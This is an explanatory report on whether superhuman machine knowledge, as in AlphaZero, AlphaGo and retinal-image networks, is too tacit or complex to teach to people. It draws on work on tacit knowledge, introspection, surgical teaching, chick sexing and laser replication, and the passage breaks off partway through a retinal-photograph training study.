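# Whether some superhuman knowledge is too tacit or complex to transmit to humans

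## What does the claim say, and what would count as passing knowledge on?

Superhuman competence means performing a task reliably better than the best humans. Computers have had it in chess since 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, and DeepMind's AlphaFold now predicts the folded shapes of proteins better than people can. People mostly use such programs by putting in a question and taking the answer. The claim is that people sometimes could not learn what makes the answers good, however well they were taught, because part of the competence rests on knowledge that nobody can put into words, or that would take more words than a person can absorb.

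If the claim is false, the remedy is better teaching. If it is true, people will have to rely on some machine judgements whose grounds they can never understand. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) describes the worry that institutions will get used to consequential decisions whose real logic cannot be understood by the people who are supposed to govern them. A fluent explanation in English does not solve this, because an argument can be persuasive without being valid.

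### How a program comes to outperform people

One route is self-play, in which a program learns a game by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known case, DeepMind's AlphaZero. AlphaZero uses a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, which takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the game's result. Before choosing a move, the program searches ahead by simulating moves and replies, using the network's outputs to focus on the promising ones. After each game, training adjusts the numbers so that the network's move probabilities come closer to those produced by the search and its estimate comes closer to the actual result. The improved network makes the search better, which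 in turn produces better training data.

AlphaZero began with random moves and the rules of the game. After four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, it overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program at the time. The fully trained version lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish. The same design also learned Go and shogi (Japanese chess), but it had to be trained separately for each game. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

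Another route is training on large amounts of human data, as with models that learn to predict text. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, gives five reasons why imitation need not stop at the human level. A model can average out the random errors of many people, combine the expertise of many specialists, fill the gaps between what different people know, or start from assumptions that fit the world better than ours. It can also pick up tacit knowledge, which people show in performance but cannot fully state. If a model predicts people's judgements accurately, its parameters contain the pattern behind them, and a program can use that pattern to search for the best possible case, which the people themselves cannot do. Cunningham found little clear evidence at the time that training on human data had produced superhuman results.

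An endgame database is a table, computed without any learning, that gives the perfect result and the best moves for every chess position with a few given pieces. A program starts from every possible checkmate and works backwards, one move at a time, until it has covered all the positions. According to ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview*, the first public set for seven pieces took up about 140 terabytes, a later format cut that to well over 18, and each extra piece multiplies the size by more than 100. The chess website Lichess now offers part of the eight-piece set, and that part takes up 63 tebibytes, according to Lichess' *Op1*.

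### Three sources of the advantage

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) say a machine's advantage can come from computing power, new ways of reasoning over what people already know, or knowledge that people do not possess. They count only the last two as superhuman knowledge.

The endgame database is an almost pure case of computing power. Anyone who knows the rules of chess could fill in the table by hand, given enough time, and it contains no idea that its makers lacked. One of AlphaZero's plans that Schut and colleagues describe looks more like new reasoning over known facts. White first provokes a small weakness in the pawns around the enemy king, which is an ordinary idea, and then uses it to justify the unusual idea of giving up the queen for two lesser pieces and carrying on calmly. Their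 example of knowledge that people lack is the 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which surprised the commentators and Lee himself. The boundary between new reasoning and new knowledge is vague, which is probably why Schut and colleagues do not insist on it.

The distinction between knowledge and computing power matters much more. A person who fully understands long multiplication will still lose to a calculator, but nobody would call that a failure of teaching, because the person has nothing left to learn about the method.

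### Fact, understanding and skill

People use "passing on knowledge" for at least three things: passing on a fact, an understanding or a skill. *Eight-piece tablebases*, a chess writer's report on the new databases, describes a record position in which one side can force a win in exactly 400 moves, by a route that the writer says defies human understanding. One sentence is enough to pass on the fact that the position is a win, but the listener has to take it on trust. A person who understood why it is a win could explain what the moves are for. A person with the skill could win the position, and others like it, against the best defence. Someone can have the understanding without the skill, as a music critic may understand very well why a performance works and play no instrument.

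*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes a similar distinction in research between discoveries that scientists must accept on authority and those they can use to solve problems, predict observations or design experiments they couldn't before. Its test goes back to the computer scientist Donald Michie, who required the strongest kind of machine learner to measurably improve the people it teaches.

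In this report, transmitting knowledge means getting it across so that the learner does better on new cases without the teacher's help. Testing on new cases rules out memorised answers, and withholding help rules out learners who merely relay the machine's advice. A fact taken on trust passes this test only if it is general enough to guide other cases.

*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) reports an example that meets the standard. Its 1,155 participants made ten moves through a network of points, where each link brought a gain or a loss. The best strategy was to accept several small losses early on to reach the largest gains. Only one of the 600 participants in groups without machines found it. In 15 other groups, the first generation of eight players included three machine players that had trained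 on 1,000 such networks. People in each later generation picked a player from the generation before, watched recordings of that player's moves, and then solved new networks alone. In 9 of the 15 groups, people kept using the machines' strategy through the last generation, four generations after the machines had gone. Between 30% and 50% of the people in these groups also described the strategy in writing, although nobody had explained it to them in words.

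The result shows that knowledge that is hard to discover is not necessarily hard to pass on, a distinction that much loose talk about alien machine knowledge misses. But the strategy fits into a sentence, so the result does not show that everything a machine knows can be passed on to humans.

The standard has two weaknesses. People improve with practice alone, so a fair test needs a comparison group that gets the practice without the teaching. Improvement also doesn't show that all the knowledge was transmitted. If a club player gains 50 rating points from a program that is 1,500 points stronger, the player has learned something, but a defender of the claim can reply that the interesting part was not transmitted. A test should therefore measure how much of the gap closes and whether further teaching keeps closing it.

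### The argument in five steps

Defenders rarely write the argument out in full. It needs something like these steps:

1. Some systems outperform all humans at certain tasks.
2. Their advantage rests partly on knowledge, and not only on speed.
3. Nobody can state that knowledge, or a full statement of it is too large for a person to absorb.
4. Examples and practice do not get it across either.
5. So nobody can transmit it to people.

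Match results settle premise 1 for games. In other domains, it depends on how performance is measured. Where people's own judgements define the right answer, as with the meaning of an ordinary sentence, no machine can score above those judgements. Cunningham also distinguishes between beating the average person, beating the best person, and beating the best answer anyone gives to each question. Here, superhuman competence means beating the best person.

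The most direct evidence for premise 2 comes from measuring how much strength a chess program keeps when its search is switched off. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program with the same design, each with and without search. The ratings are in Elo, where a 400-point lead means an expected score of about ten to one, and they are valid only for comparing programs within the tournament.

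| Program | Network alone, by move probability | Network alone, by estimated result | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

That test used a modest 400 simulations per move. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) tested much deeper search with a small network trained for two and a half days on a single eight-processor machine. On a scale set by matches against Stockfish, the network rated 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 simulations per move. So a great deal of the superhuman margin comes from computation during play.

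Computation isn't the whole explanation, though. AlphaZero won its 2017 match against Stockfish while examining about 80 thousand positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. Its network's judgement made up for the difference in speed. Training can also turn calculation into something much more like knowledge. Ruoss and colleagues trained a network on some 15 billion move evaluations by Stockfish, which searches, and the network played well without searching at all.

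Several papers call chess networks that play without search "grandmaster-level". In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) think this label goes beyond the evidence, because the same network rated 2,895 against people in fast online games but 2,299 in a tournament of programs, and nobody had tested any of these networks at the slow time controls of serious chess. Premise 2 therefore holds for chess only in a limited form. The networks may well contain particular ideas that no human has, but nobody has shown that their knowledge as a whole, without search, exceeds that of the best humans.

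Premise 3 makes two different claims, and each needs its own evidence. Researchers can test whether knowledge resists statement by trying to write down what a network is doing and checking the description. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) split the inner activity of Leela Chess Zero into thousands of features and wrote rules in chess terms for some of them. One feature responds to the opponent's knights, and its rule fits perfectly. Another seemed to mark threats of immediate checkmate by the enemy queen. Its rule held in 67% of the cases where the feature was active, but the feature was active in only 10% of the cases where the rule held, so the rule describes something much broader than what the feature detects. Lin and colleagues attribute such mismatches to the network dividing one idea among several features. If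 they are right, the rule may be less wrong than the 10% figure suggests.

The other half of premise 3 is about size. At 25 characters a second, a person would need about 88,000 years to read 63 tebibytes. But that is the size of one table, and the shrinking of the seven-piece set shows how much size depends on the format. Supporting the premise requires showing that no statement short enough for a person would do the same job, which is far harder than pointing to a long one. However, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists much larger working memory (the store for what one is currently thinking about) and faster input and output among machines' advantages over people.

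Arguments for the claim often leave out premise 4, but they fail without it, because people learn a great deal that nobody states to them. Only teaching experiments provide evidence about this premise. Participants in a study by Brinkmann and colleagues learned by watching, and in a small study by Schut and colleagues, four chess grandmasters solved more new puzzles after seeing AlphaZero's solutions to similar ones. But in pilot versions of the network game, strategies that required long and precise sequences of actions were too complex for participants to learn and pass on. Those participants had a few minutes, though, so their failure is weak evidence that people would still fail after ten years.

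### Not yet, too costly, or impossible

The conclusion says that nobody *can* transmit the knowledge, and "can" covers three claims of very different strength.

Knowledge may not have been taught yet. A grandmother may make a soup that nobody else in the family can make because nobody has watched her make it. Or knowledge may take too much time and effort to be worth teaching. A family doctor could learn to do heart surgery, but it would take years, and no hospital would arrange that for one patient when it can send for a surgeon. Or knowledge may be impossible to teach. A person born without the eye cells needed to tell red from green cannot be taught to do it by looking. She can still learn which apple is red if someone tells her, but she cannot learn to see the difference herself.

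A failed lesson supports only the weakest of these claims. Supporting "too costly" requires a record of how much learners gain per hour and where the gains stop, and better teaching can change the answer. Supporting "impossible" requires an argument from some fixed limit, in human memory or in mathematics, and a reason to think no other route avoids it. One successful learner refutes the claim of impossibility for that piece of knowledge.

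Writers can easily slide from saying that humans have not learned something to saying that they cannot. Brinkmann and colleagues write that AlphaFold's discoveries have "not (yet)" turned into new human intuitions, and in the next sentence they class AlphaFold as an unlearnable discovery. Their evidence supports only the weaker claim, that humans have not yet gained new intuitions from it.

*On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) argues that transmitting some superhuman knowledge to humans is impossible. It treats understanding a move as breaking it down into steps that are each small enough for a human mind. If a machine's strategy is irreducible, meaning that nothing much shorter can reproduce it, then no such steps exist, and people can confirm that the strategy wins but never understand how. The reasoning is fair for irreducible strategies, but the paper calls AlphaGo's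 move 37 a definitive example without showing that the strategy behind it is irreducible. The Go studies that Brinkmann and colleagues cite also found that human players have improved markedly since that move.

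## What do human experts know that they cannot say?

Step 3 of the argument is that nobody can state what the machine knows, or that a full statement would be too large for a person to take in. The first of these claims comes from an older idea about people. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi opened his 1966 book *The Tacit Dimension* with the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that people can recognize a familiar face among a million others but usually can't say how. Psychologists and sociologists have since studied what skilled people leave unsaid, and why. Their findings are the best guide to what it might mean for a machine to have knowledge that nobody can state.

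### Polanyi's thesis

In *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966), Polanyi argued that people cannot put some of their knowledge into words because they attend to one thing by relying on many others. Someone who feels their way in the dark with a stick notices the objects at its tip, although the hand feels only pressure on the palm. Polanyi called the awareness of the object focal and the awareness of the pressure subsidiary. People can name what they attend to focally, but Polanyi thought they were uncertain or entirely ignorant of the things they merely rely on. Turning attention to those things can even ruin the performance, as when a pianist concentrates on his fingers and freezes.

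He also cited an experiment in which the psychologists Richard Lazarus and Robert McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The participants soon showed signs of expecting the shock when a shock syllable appeared, but they could not identify those syllables when questioned.

His best-known case is the bicycle. A rider who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and the curve brings the bicycle upright. The radius of the curve should be proportional to *v*²/*a*, where *v* is the speed and *a* is the angle of imbalance. Once gravity is included, a rider moving at 5 metres a second and tipping by 5 degrees needs a curve with a radius of about 29 metres. Riders do this without knowing the formula, and learning the formula does not teach anyone to ride.

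Polanyi makes two separate claims about riding a bicycle, the most famous example of tacit knowledge in the literature. He says that riders cannot state the rule they follow, and that the rule is no use to a learner even when stated. Neither claim means that the rule cannot be written down, since Polanyi printed it.

Polanyi went further and held that all knowledge rests on tacit knowledge. A person who has never seen a car can memorize a driving manual but will still have to connect its words to the pedals, and no manual can do that for him. If Polanyi is right, even arithmetic has a tacit part, yet schools teach it to almost every child. So finding a tacit part in a machine's knowledge would not show that people can't learn it.

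### Ryle's chess player

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle had reached a related conclusion twenty years earlier by argument alone. *Knowing How and Knowing That* (Ryle, 1946) attacked the view that acting intelligently means thinking of the right rule and then obeying it. Thinking of a rule is itself something that people do well or badly. If doing a thing well required first thinking of a rule, then thinking of that rule well would require first thinking of another, and nobody could ever begin. Ryle compared this to a world in which money comes only from loans, where nobody can borrow because nobody has any money to start with.

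Applying a rule raises the same problem. Ryle imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical tip he can think of. The opponent memorises them all but still plays badly, because he doesn't see which tip fits the position in front of him. Tips about when to use the tips wouldn't solve this, because he would also have to see when those apply. Similarly, a pupil may accept the premises of an argument but fail to see that the conclusion follows. If the teacher adds "if these premises are true, the conclusion is true", the pupil can accept that too and still not see it.

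Ryle wrote that it is always possible in principle, if not in practice, to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed, so he did not think good players know things that cannot be stated. He did deny that hearing the explanation makes the listener skilled. His argument therefore doesn't support premise 3, but it does explain how a learner could have a complete statement of a machine's knowledge and still play no better.

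### Is know-how knowledge of facts after all?

In *Knowing How* (2001), Stanley and Williamson revived the view, which Ryle had attacked, that knowing how to do something is one kind of knowing that something is the case. Their argument starts from grammar. Someone who knows where her piano is knows a fact that answers a question. "Mary knows how to play the piano" has the same form, so on this view Mary also knows an answer to a question: there is some way of playing the piano, and she knows that she could play it that way.

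People can avoid Ryle's regress because they often use what they know without first contemplating it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, the philosopher Carl Ginet gave the example in 1975 of someone who leaves a room by turning the doorknob. She acts on her knowledge that the knob opens the door without needing to put it to herself in words.

The harder objection is that someone can know the required fact and still lack the skill. Suppose a swimming instructor points at a swimmer and tells a pupil, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The pupil believes her, and it is true, so the pupil now knows the fact but would still drown. Defenders answer that the pupil has to know the fact in a practical way, and not just as an onlooker. Critics such as John Koethe suspect that knowing a fact "in a practical way" is know-how under another name. Others distrust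 arguments from English grammar, since Russian has a separate verb for having a skill, and that verb never introduces a question such as "how to swim".

Some opponents appeal to the patient H.M., who could no longer form new memories of facts or events after surgeons removed parts of his brain to relieve his epilepsy. Yet he got better over ten trials at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, so his skill grew without adding to his store of facts. Defenders point out that he needed the task explained again before each trial, so facts still played some part.

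This dispute matters little for the question of transmission, because both camps can accept that telling sometimes fails. Even if Stanley and Williamson are right that skills consist of facts, an expert may not be able to teach them just by stating them. Stanley's own example is a boxer who can only act out his style and say, "This is the way I fight against a southpaw" (a left-hander). Stanley counts that as putting the knowledge into words, but a listener who couldn't see the boxer would learn nothing from it. The grammar of "knows how" and the regress argument don't show whether anybody can produce a description that a learner could use.

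### Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge

The sociologist Harry Collins spent decades watching scientists try to copy each other's equipment, including a laser that nobody managed to build from written instructions alone. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he complains that writers confuse knowledge that people *have not* stated with knowledge that they *cannot* state. He sorts tacit knowledge by what keeps people from stating it.

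**Relational** tacit knowledge goes unsaid for social reasons. The expert may want to keep a secret, or may not realise what the listener doesn't know. When the Japanese company Matsushita was developing a home bread machine in the 1980s, its engineers could not get the kneading right. One developer apprenticed herself to a hotel baker and noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. After a year of experiments, the team had a machine that did the same. Collins uses this as his example of knowledge that people could state with a bit more effort.

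A machine can hold relational knowledge, because the company that owns it may keep its workings secret or nobody may yet have examined the part that matters. But people could remove either barrier by behaving differently, so relational knowledge supports only the weakest version of the claim, that people have not yet learned what the machine knows.

**Somatic** tacit knowledge goes unsaid because of how human bodies and brains work. One of Collins's examples is balancing on a bicycle. No human can ride by using Polanyi's formula, but a robot with much faster reactions might. Skilled typists also slow down if they consciously follow the rules they learned as beginners. Collins attributes this to human beings rather than to typing, since an automatic typing machine would have no such trouble.

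A machine might have somatic knowledge, as a cyclist does, if it performs well but has no access to the processes that make it do so. The bicycle also suggests the opposite case, in which a machine follows a rule that its makers wrote down, and people can read and understand every term of the rule but can't carry it out in time. Since the rule is already fully stated, the machine's only advantage is speed, which premise 2 excludes.

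**Collective** tacit knowledge belongs to a society. Balance is enough to ride a bicycle in an empty car park, but riding in traffic also takes a feel for what drivers and pedestrians expect of each other, which changes from city to city. According to a passage on Collins's work in the blog Knowledge Problem (2010), nobody can describe these conventions moment by moment, and only humans can know them. Collins is a little more careful in his book. He writes that machines will not be able to copy such actions until somebody solves the "socialization problem" of getting a machine to take part in social life, which he did not expect in the foreseeable future.

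Language models have since picked up many conventions of conversation from enormous amounts of human writing, without anyone spelling them out. That counts against the view that only humans can know such things, though it doesn't show that the models take part in a society as people do. Collective knowledge is unlikely to include anything people can't learn, because people already have it. The exception would be a community of machines that developed its own conventions. A person might have to live among the machines to learn these conventions, and might be far too slow to do so. Collins's definition doesn't rule this out.

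*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* raises a good objection to this scheme. Collins counts a rider's knowledge as less tacit because a robot somewhere could use the formula. But the robot changes nothing about the rider, who still can't say how he balances. According to this objection, Collins meant to describe what the rider knows, but instead described the task of riding and how far people can explain it.

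This seems right about the rider. Premise 3, however, is about what *anybody* can state, so Collins looks in the right place. The philosopher of education Gary Fenstermacher made the same distinction, noting that what a person cannot articulate may still be possible to represent formally. For example, a teacher may be unable to explain how she senses that a class is lost, but a patient observer may work out the signs she responds to and write them down.

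Machines make it less clear what "represent" means. Polanyi said we cannot tell each other how we recognize faces, yet a face-recognition program does it, and every number in the program is recorded. Collins asks whether a successful program should count as explicit knowledge even if no human could carry out its instructions. Under the definition used here it should not, because explicit knowledge must be in a form that another person can follow. Otherwise premise 3 would be false of every computer program, and uninteresting.

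### How well do people report their own thinking?

Psychologists have tested how well people can report on their own judgements, and the best-known results are discouraging. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 passers-by in a shop chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had played any part.

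In another of their studies, students memorised pairs of words and then answered seemingly unrelated questions. Learning "ocean–moon", for instance, was meant to make them more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Such pairs doubled the share of expected answers, from 10% to 20%. The students could remember nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as the reason for their answers. They said Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

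Nisbett and Wilson also compared participants' explanations with the guesses of outsiders who had only read a description of the situation. The explanations and guesses tended to agree, even when both were wrong. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own choices mostly by applying common-sense theories about why anyone would choose that way, not by observing the cause in their own minds.

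Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that the quality of a report depends on what the experimenter asks for and when. People can report what is currently in their working memory. Someone doing mental arithmetic aloud will say "seven eights, fifty-six, carry the five", which is good evidence of the steps. Reports go wrong when the question concerns something the person never attended to or has forgotten, or when the experimenter asks *why*, because the person then has to come up with a theory. Nisbett and Wilson had asked the shoppers to explain choices that were affected by something the shoppers had never noticed.

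Later evidence supports part of this reply. In *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (2011), Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best pooled 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. Thinking aloud made no measurable difference to task performance (a correlation of −0.03), while having to describe or explain their actions improved people's performance. So thinking aloud does not disturb the thinking, but these results do not show that it captures all of it.

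The two positions are closer than the titles suggest. People describe the steps they attend to well and everything else poorly, and practice lets them stop attending to a step. A learner driver can tell you when she presses the clutch, but after ten years she may have to watch her own foot to tell you. The best performers may therefore be worse than middling ones at saying what they do.

### What surgeons leave out

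Studies of surgical teaching have measured this using cognitive task analysis, a structured interview in which a researcher takes an expert through a task step by step, asking what they look for, what the alternatives are and how they choose between them.

In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Reveal the Instructional Limitations of Experts in the Teaching of Procedural Skills* (2014), Maura Sullivan, Kenneth Yates and colleagues filmed three expert surgeons teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency cut into the windpipe through the front of the neck. They compared what the surgeons said with a 46-step reference list they had drawn up using interviews with other surgeons.

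| Kind of step | Steps on the list | Average share the teachers left out |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 71% |
| Actions | 27 | 51% |
| Decisions | 5 | 73% |

While teaching, the surgeons explained *how* to carry out an action only 13% of the time. When interviewed later, they described 44% of the steps unprompted and 66% after the interviewer's questions.

An earlier study of a different operation had similar results. In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (2012), Richard Clark, Carla Pugh and colleagues asked expert trauma surgeons to describe how to insert a temporary tube into a damaged artery in the thigh. Surgeons working from memory left out nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. One surgeon interviewed with the structured method gave a fuller and more accurate description than several surgeons did from memory.

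These samples are tiny, and the figures could easily move by ten or twenty points with other surgeons. A surgeon may skip a step because he can't bring it to mind or because he thinks it too obvious to mention, and the second case is relational in Collins's sense. The jump from 44% to 66% shows that patient questioning can draw out a good part of what surgeons leave unsaid. The most important limit is that surgeons supplied the reference list by talking. A step that no surgeon could put into words would never have got onto it, so the studies can detect only omissions of steps that at least one surgeon could describe.

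### The catch that fielders cannot describe

Catching a high ball in baseball or cricket is a skill whose rule came from outside. The fielder runs to where the ball will land, often starting before it reaches the top of its flight. The physicist Seville Chapman showed in *Catching a Baseball* (1968) how simple the task could be. Without air resistance, a ball that is in the air for a time *T* has height *gt*(*T* − *t*)/2 at time *t*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. If it travels horizontally at speed *v*, its horizontal distance from the landing point is *v*(*T* − *t*). A fielder standing at that point looks up at an angle whose tangent is the height divided by the distance. This simplifies to *gt*/2*v*, which grows at a constant rate.

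As a fielder watches a fly ball, the tangent of his angle of gaze above the horizontal grows faster and faster if the ball is going to land behind him, and its growth slows if the ball is going to land in front of him. If he runs so that the tangent grows at a steady rate, he will arrive where the ball comes down without having worked out where that is. In *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball or Only How to Get There?* (1996), Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes found that people running to catch balls ran at speeds that kept the acceleration of the tangent close to zero.

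In *Implicit Knowledge and Motor Skill*, Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010) asked people who could catch a ball what they knew about catching. Most could not describe how their angle of gaze changes during a catch. Many failed to recognise the right description just after making a catch, and some confidently chose descriptions that would have guaranteed a miss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ball players also believe that they watch the ball the whole time, although their gaze jumps ahead of it during its flight.

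### What this means for premise 3

The surgeons had mostly not said what they knew, and they said much more when questioned properly. The fielders could not say what they knew at all, but a physicist wrote it down in a few lines of algebra. Premise 3 requires knowledge that nobody can state, including people who study the performer from outside, and none of the human evidence shows knowledge of that kind. The human cases do show that an expert's silence or confident wrong answer is very poor evidence that such knowledge exists. The same goes for a machine that performs well and explains itself badly.

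Face recognition comes closest to the stronger case. Programs can recognise faces, yet nobody seems to have produced a written rule that would let one person pick out another's friend in a crowd. But the obstacle may be the rule's length, since a program that recognises faces has been written down in full. If so, the case belongs to the other half of premise 3, which is about size.

A defender of the claim can still reasonably reply that people trying to describe a superhuman skill know less about the task than the performer does. Chapman, by contrast, could describe the catch because physicists understood falling balls better than fielders do, and the surgical researchers could compare each surgeon with what other surgeons knew. But researchers can read every number inside a neural network and rerun it as often as they like, which nobody can do with a fielder's brain. They can also test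 a description without understanding the task better than the machine does, by checking whether the description predicts what the machine will do next. Lin and colleagues did a version of this for single features of a chess network, with mixed results.

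## Can a skill be taught without being put into words?

Fielders can't say how they catch, yet children learn to catch when someone keeps throwing them a ball. According to premise 4, some of what machines know is different because people can't learn it through words, examples or practice.

### Building a laser from the literature

Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. Nobody else had managed much more than half that pressure. The device was small and fairly cheap, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971, Harry Collins interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) reports that nobody he spoke to had got the laser working from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports,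 though several had tried.

The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. Even then, their first attempt often failed and they had to ask again. Two scientists told Collins that they had tried and failed to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built a laser.

Part of the trouble was secrecy. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that its articles always included enough to prove that the team had built the laser, but never enough for anyone else to build it. But the builders also didn't know which details mattered. One laser worked because of a property of its transformer that everyone at the time thought insignificant. Another laboratory supplied equations for the curved shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which one group found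 impossibly difficult. Another British group filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked perfectly.

So the visitors learned things their hosts could not have written down, because the hosts did not know they knew them. That is evidence against premise 4 as a general rule about unstated knowledge. It is weaker evidence that the knowledge could not be put into words, because within a few years someone had published an article with scale drawings and part numbers, and companies were selling the finished laser.

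Collins (2001) found a similar pattern in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*. The quality factor, or Q, of a crystal indicates how long it rings after someone sets it vibrating. For about 20 years, a team in Moscow had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire, while Western laboratories got no higher than about 50 million. Physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, without success. After he came back for another week in June 1999, the group measured a value above 100 million. One of the Glasgow physicists later met the standard for transmission by repeating the measurement in California on a different crystal, with no Russian present.

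Some of what the group had learned was easy to say once they had noticed it, such as hanging the crystal from a very short thread. Greasing the thread was harder to explain. It needed a little grease, which the Russian visitor applied by running the thread over the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. A Russian book had already mentioned pork fat, but nobody could put the right amount into words. A Glasgow physicist judged it by the faint band the thread left on the crystal. Collins argues that people can pass on a habit like this without either side realising it matters, and that scientists often become able to state it later, as they understand the experiment better.

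### Sorting chicks

Chick sexing is the standard example of a skill that can't be put into words. Egg producers want to separate female chicks from males soon after hatching, so they don't spend money feeding birds that will never lay. Professional sexers do this by looking at a tiny bump, called the bead, inside the chick's rear opening. Horsey (2002) notes in *The art of chicken sexing* that experts claim that in many cases they have no idea how they decide.

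Professional chick sexers learned to tell males from females by sorting live birds while an expert checked the results. Psychologists use the term perceptual learning for getting better at seeing a difference through practice. Five professionals, none of whom remembered being shown a diagram, estimated that they had needed an average of 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy and 3.3 years to reach their best, about 99.4% at 960 birds an hour. They sorted roughly a million birds a year.

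Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tried a much quicker way to teach the skill. They watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the important part of each of 18 photographs. The beads he circled bulged outwards in males and were flat, pointed or hollow in females. Biederman and Shiffrar put this on one sheet of paper, with a few sketches and directions for finding the bead.

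They then tested 36 students and academics who had never sexed a chick. Everyone judged the 18 photographs without learning which answers were right. One group then spent about a minute reading the sheet before both groups judged the photographs again in a new order. The group with the sheet improved from 60.5% correct to 84%, while the other group, for which Biederman and Shiffrar report 16 people, went from 59.0% to 54.1%. The five professionals averaged 72%. After reading the sheet, the novices also tended to get the same pictures wrong as the professionals did, and the correlation between novices' and professionals' scores on each picture rose from 0.21 to 0.82.

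The novices had not overtaken the professionals at the real job. The photographs showed mostly rare and difficult types, and a professional with a live chick can press on the bead to see its shape better. One female's bead looked rounded in its photograph, and all five professionals got it wrong. Handling the chick is also a skill, which the sheet did not teach. Biederman and Shiffrar also tested their rule on the same 18 photographs they had used to work it out, so they did not show how well it works on other photographs.

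Chick sexers did learn their trade from practice with almost no explanation, and people cite them to show that practice can pass on what words can't. But most of the visual skill turns out to fit on the one-page sheet, and the better that sheet works, the less the case shows about knowledge beyond words. Chick sexing is therefore stronger evidence against premise 3 than its reputation suggests, and weaker evidence against premise 4.

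The sheet left out the rare types, in which the simple difference in shape does not show. Professionals spent most of their years of practice learning these. One sexer counted 45 types for each sex, and another had heard that there were over a thousand. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that sexers recognise these types one by one, and that an album of labelled pictures could speed up the learning a lot. So the last few per cent of accuracy may depend on examples, but learners did get those examples.

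### Telling a man's eye from a woman's

Doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease. Ophthalmologists cannot tell a man's retina from a woman's in these photographs, but neural networks can. Researchers usually score the networks by the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a network rates a randomly chosen man's photograph as more likely to be male than a randomly chosen woman's. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

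The most famous network for predicting sex from retinal photographs (Poplin and colleagues, 2018) reached an AUC of 0.97 after training on about 1.78 million images, according to *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) noted in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had replicated the result. A later network came close, with an AUC of 0.93 after training on 84,743 photographs, according to *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs*, but its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on photographs from a different clinic.

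To see whether people could learn to tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, first had to find out what to teach. They trained their own network and made images showing which parts of a photograph affected its answer, and which changes to an eye would shift that answer toward male or female. From these images they drew up 14 guesses about how men's and women's eyes differ. Nine held up on 100 new photographs, and five of those held up on 400 more. On average, men's retinas have longer blood vessels with more branches and more junctions, the vessels cover more of one quarter of the retina, and the area around the optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye) is darker.

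Delavari and colleagues then taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of such photographs. In the test, participants saw 100 pairs of photographs, each with one man's eye and one woman's, and had to pick the man's. Before training, the ophthalmologists got 51.6% right and the others 52.0%, which is no better than guessing. In the training, which took about 15 minutes, participants saw a short presentation with descriptions and pictures, then judged 50 practice pairs and learned the right answer after each one.

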